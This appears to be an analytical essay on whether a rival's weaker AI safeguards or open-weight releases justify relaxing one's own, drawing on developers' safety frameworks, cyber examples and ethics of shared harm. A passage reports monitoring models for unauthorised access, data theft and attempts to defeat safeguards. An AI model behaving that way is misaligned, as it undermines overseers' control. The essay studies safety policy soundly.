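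Lambert cited the Firefox result to show how much has to go right for an attacker before anyone is harmed, including getting people to visit a malicious website. That is a fair reason not to count an exploit as a catastrophe. But the experiment also shows that a head start can lose some of its value in its last few days. If a developer uses Mythos to find a flaw, publishes the fix and then takes two weeks to deliver it, anyone with GLM-5.3 may have time to attack users who are still waiting. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, and Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. They don't say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

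### How much the quiet months prove

By early December, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about three months without a visible catastrophe. This is strong evidence against the most alarming forecasts but weak evidence against more moderate ones. If such a model had a 90% chance of causing a disaster each month, the chance of three months without one would be one in a thousand. If the chance of a disaster were 50% a year, three months would still pass without one 84% of the time.

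Attackers need time to adopt new tools, as businesses do. Spies try to go unnoticed, and a company may discover a theft long after it happened. Even then, investigators may be unable to tell which model the attacker used, because an open-weight model running on private computers leaves no records with its developer. Many smaller crimes could add up to serious harm even if none looked like a catastrophe. A count of attacks reported over the next year would therefore be more informative than the absence of a huge attack so far, provided analysts accounted for other changes in crime.

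### Whether restrictions hurt defenders more

A head start for selected partners leaves every other defender with weaker tools. The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks this does more harm than good. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, which they can check before release. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so he expects defenders to gain more from better tools. He would make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

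Saxe's earlier post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, gives a reason to take monitoring seriously. It explained that attackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets, because the companies kept records. He thought this had helped to limit their use of AI agents. In his view, GLM-5.2 removed that risk in June by letting attackers run a nearly equivalent model in private, just as the US government was cutting defenders off from Mythos. The post is more urgent than his July article, in which he wrote that "the sky is not falling", but the two are compatible, because the post describes what attackers had become able to do and the article describes what they had done so far.

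One reply is that defenders lack people to fix flaws more than they lack tools to find them. Giving Mythos to thousands more researchers would send more reports to maintainers who cannot handle the ones they have. This reply is somewhat persuasive for volunteer projects, but less so for a company that wants to check its own code. The 2,100 repairs by users of Opus 4.7 suggest that such companies can work quickly when they have access.

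In the example with 1,000 flaws, exposure can be counted in flaw-months, where one flaw-month is one unfixed flaw within attackers' reach for one month. If defenders have a six-month lead and fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, exposure after the lead ends totals about 1,080 flaw-months. If everyone gets the model on the first day and defenders fix flaws twice as fast, the total is about 2,160. Wider access would have to make repairs four times as fast to make up for the lost lead.

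But if a restricted group would take a year to fix half of the flaws, wider access would only have to make repairs about 1.4 times as fast. Saxe's case is therefore strongest where repairs under restriction are slow, as they seem to be in much open-source software. The calculation also understates his case by assuming that attackers have full use of the model from the first day. If monitoring and safeguards kept most of them out, wider access would not have to speed up repairs as much.

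Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help attackers work in secret, but he thinks it is more dangerous for companies to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers. His own account of monitoring weakens this part of his proposal, because nobody can monitor an open-weight model on a private computer. AISI also notes that a release cannot be undone.

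Anthropic has since moved partway towards Saxe's position. The Hacker News reports that in October it gave more vetted security teams access to models with reduced safeguards. That helps professional defenders who can pass the checks, but a small business with no security staff is unlikely to apply. It may benefit more from the basic measures Saxe also recommends, such as updating old software and requiring more than a password to log in.

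## Whether a rival's weaker safeguards excuse one's own

Developers can also use the argument to decide how strictly to guard their own models. Suppose a pharmacist requires a prescription for a strong painkiller, while the pharmacy across the road sells it to anyone. If everyone she turns away buys it there, her rule prevents no overdoses, and she may see little reason to keep it. An AI company whose rival offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards can reason the same way.

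Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen safety policies AI organisations had published by October 2025 stated or implied this reasoning. They note that it is unusual elsewhere, and find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they found is biosecurity research, where one more laboratory studying a virus that several already hold may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

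### What the policies allowed in 2025

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception. If another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own, because its models would add little to the risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

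OpenAI added a similar clause, with more conditions, to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a model with highly dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. A less prominent passage, which has none of these conditions, says that OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards can therefore influence an ordinary release decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause.

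Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 policy that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company dropped that sentence in September but kept a provision for adjusting its protection against theft if other public models were about as capable and less secure.

Under its policy of February 2025, Meta considered rivals' models at an earlier stage, when deciding whether a model was dangerous at all. Meta asked whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and rated it critical only if the catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this test could clear every model in a group of equally dangerous ones. If two companies had each built a model that could guide the same attack, both models would pass because neither would be unique. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the definition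 in practice.

### What changed in 2026

Meta has since moved away from that test. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the old policy in April 2026, requires safeguards for any model that could "substantially contribute" to one of the catastrophes it covers, and two equally dangerous models can both do that. The phrase about uniquely enabling a catastrophe remains only in the highest risk tier, as one of two ways for a model to qualify. Meta also chooses which catastrophes to cover by asking what people could do without any general-purpose AI, so a rival's model can't remove a catastrophe from the list.

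Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), also from April, still takes rivals into account. In estimating how much misuse risk remains after safeguards, one factor the company may consider is whether another company's public model has reached the same danger level with less effective safeguards, in which case Google's release is "less likely to materially increase risk". Unlike OpenAI's clause, this does not oblige the company to tell the public or to stay more protective than the rival. The framework does not list this factor for risks from a model's own misbehaviour, which is sensible because a rival's badly behaved model does not make Google's any less likely to cause an accident. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

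Anthropic made the biggest change when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The earlier policy had committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, apart from the exception for careless rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Its own plans are still substantial. For example, it says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

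An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. The first two rows below concern models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
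| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments do not cover the case in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not every competitor is careful, so it has not committed to any delay. One careless competitor is enough to cancel the commitment in the second row. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it does not promise to pause.

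The new policy does require more openness. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and it commits to saying when that risk is significant even if its own marginal contribution is small. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

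These rules make it harder for Anthropic to rely on the argument quietly, but they don't make the argument correct. Anthropic describes it as accounting for risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but the risk from a rival's system is often avoidable, because a new law or customer pressure could make the rival improve its safeguards.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document written mostly in 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises to build stronger monitoring, alignment and security into the framework, but does not mention the clause on rivals. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using the existing framework on 1 September,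 when it gave Astra its highest cyber risk rating.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, has no clause on rivals' safeguards. It says OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for measuring how much a model helps novices with biological weapons. Even if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards because of a rival, it would still have to meet that standard.

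### What a company would have to verify

According to Williams and colleagues, before a company uses a rival's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own, it must establish that the rival's model has crossed the danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase total risk. The policies they reviewed did not explain how companies would check any of this.

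Companies have trouble judging the risks of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic would know less about a competitor's model. Published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and different companies' tests may not be comparable.

A rival's safeguards are also hard to assess. A company may keep some of them secret, and others may not be apparent from how the model answers. Outsiders can partly assess the safeguards by attacking them, as FAR.AI did with four companies' models. But such an attack does not necessarily show whether the company would later notice a real criminal and close his account.

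The effect on total risk depends on whether attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues say companies would need to define how large an increase counts as "meaningful", the word in OpenAI's policy, or more than "small", the word in Anthropic's old one. If a company is 80% sure that each of the three conditions about attackers holds, and its doubts are independent, it should be only 51% sure that relaxing its safeguards is harmless.

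A company that overrates a rival's model or underrates the rival's safeguards may relax its own safeguards when it should not. These mistakes are more dangerous than the opposite ones, which only lead the company to keep safeguards it could have done without. Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could make the more dangerous mistakes more likely.

A rival's safeguards are easier to assess when its model is open-weight, because anyone can test it at length and find out how easily its refusals can be removed, as OpenAI did with its own gpt-oss. A company therefore has its best chance of justifying weaker safeguards when an equally capable open-weight model exists, and a much poorer chance when it cites another company's closed model.

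### How standards can erode

Even accurate judgements could start what Williams and colleagues call a "race to the bottom". Suppose three companies' safeguards stop 90%, 80% and 40% of attackers. If the two more careful companies only had to stay more protective than the third, both could drop to 41%. If the third then dropped to 20%, they could drop to 21%. OpenAI's condition keeps it from being the least careful company, but still lets it weaken its safeguards as the least careful company weakens its own. OpenAI's other condition, about total risk, would have to prevent that.

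If every company accepted OpenAI's condition and judged its rivals perfectly, nobody could start such a race, because nobody could let their safeguards fall below a rival's. But misjudgments could start one. Suppose two companies each stop 90% of attackers, underestimate the other by five percentage points, and aim to stay one point above their estimate. The first company thinks the second stops 85%, so it drops to 86%. The second thinks the first now stops 81%, so it drops to 82%. After ten such moves, one company stops 50% of attackers and the other 54%, although both were trying to be the more careful one. OpenAI's promise to share information about its safeguards could help, because a rival with accurate information would not make this mistake.

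Standards can also fall without a careless company starting the process. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. Several companies each weaken their safeguards a little, and each can reasonably say that its own change hardly matters, but the changes add up. This resembles risk creep, except that the models do not have to become more capable. Williams and colleagues think it is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the combined effect of the changes.

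### The case for dropping a useless safeguard

The companies reply that a costly safeguard protects nobody if it doesn't change the outcome. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could handicap a developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Anthropic argues that careful developers who fell behind would also lose their ability to do safety research.

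Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and turns away 100 criminals, 98 of whom do equally well with a rival's model. If each of the other two would have committed one crime, the company is paying $5 million for each crime it prevents. It might prevent more by spending the money on repairs to free software. This is a good reason to drop the safeguard if the company has checked that the 98 do switch and it spends the money on something better. None of the clauses on rivals requires it to spend the money that way.

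The reply also applies only to harm that people can cause just as well with another model. Someone who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot was not looking for it, and would not necessarily have gone to a rival otherwise. If two companies have weak safeguards against such advice, more users are exposed to it than if only one does. Similarly, Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second could double the probability.

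OpenAI's new monitoring guards against this kind of danger. The company says it watches its models in training and testing for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. That is expensive, but the monitoring is just as useful if a rival doesn't monitor its own models. In August OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and it made neither step conditional on what its competitors did. Companies can evidently take some precautions alone despite competition, at least when their own systems are in danger.

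Safeguards can have commercial benefits too. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety may attract customers and staff and protect a company's name after an incident. A company that counts only the cost of its safeguards could therefore overestimate what it would gain by dropping them.

### Harm that would happen anyway

Suppose the pharmacist's town has the following number of overdoses a year:

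| | The other pharmacist asks for prescriptions | The other pharmacist sells to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for prescriptions | 10 | 100 |
| She sells to anyone | 100 | 100 |

As long as the other pharmacist sells to anyone, her rule of requiring prescriptions prevents no overdoses. If she drops it, he can truthfully say that requiring prescriptions himself would prevent none either. Both would then have a correct excuse, and the town would have 90 more overdoses than if both had required prescriptions.

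In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because somebody else will do it if he does not. Glover took this excuse seriously, and he was sceptical of refusing merely to keep one's own hands clean. But he warned that people who use the excuse often overlook side effects, including the effect of their example on others. If a company lowers its safeguards, for instance, its rivals may cite that to justify lowering theirs.

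Glover was less tolerant of the excuse that one's contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits each take one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but together they take everyone's lunch. Glover argued that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, which here is a hundred beans, as many as if he had emptied one bowl. The example applies to companies that each weaken their safeguards slightly, but not to a company whose safeguards really prevent nothing, because the beans each bandit took would have stayed in the bowls if he had stayed at home.

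Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), discussed harms that have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made him worse off, since he would have died anyway, yet it would be absurd to say that nobody did anything wrong. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To keep bystanders out of the set, he counted only the smallest group that could have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently. When both pharmacists sell to anyone, that group contains the two of them, because neither could have prevented the extra overdoses alone.

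Some courts have reached a similar conclusion. Courts often use a "but for" test, under which a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines in turn, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. He would have fallen ill even without any one company's share of the exposure, so none of the five would be liable under the test. At least four would have had to protect him to prevent the disease. Williams and colleagues say that courts in some jurisdictions would drop the test and hold every company liable.

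All three sources support the view that a company can share responsibility for a harm it could not have prevented alone. They do not show that the company would have reduced the harm by refraining. If the pharmacist keeps asking for prescriptions while her competitor does not, the town still has 100 overdoses. She does, however, have a strong reason to propose that they both ask, or to support a law requiring it.

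The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because both bullets hit the man and all five mines exposed the worker, whereas a criminal may use only one model. If he uses a rival's model, a company with equally weak safeguards was careless but played no part in that crime. The company did play a part if he uses its model, even though he could have managed without it. A crime committed with several models is closer to the asbestos case.

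Williams and colleagues think legal liability could be a real risk, although they do not offer a full legal analysis. The case might be particularly strong against a company that recognised a danger, introduced safeguards and later weakened them because of a competitor, since it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, and the announcement would help the public but also give a future claimant useful evidence.

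### Krueger's objection to marginal risk

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objects to judging AI developers by marginal risk. The earlier example of three developers gives one reason to agree with him. A disaster was 99.2% likely, but each developer added only 3.2 percentage points, so a standard that excuses each one because of the other two excuses all three. The standard is also circular if everyone uses it, because each company takes the others' conduct as given while the others do the same.

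The best answer to this objection is that a company can only choose between outcomes it can bring about. Absolute risk measures how bad the situation is, but a developer deciding whether to stop also has to consider what would happen if it did. If its staff would immediately join a more careless rival, stopping could make things worse, and someone who ignored marginal risk could not take that into account.

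But this does not excuse the three developers. If the disaster would kill a million people, the 3.2 percentage points that each developer adds amount to 32,000 expected deaths. That marginal risk is enormous, and looks small only next to the risk from the other two. The marginal risk is also different for a government that can stop all three, because it could lower the chance of these disasters from 99.2% to zero. A developer therefore has no argument against a law that would stop its rivals too, even though it may be right that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place.
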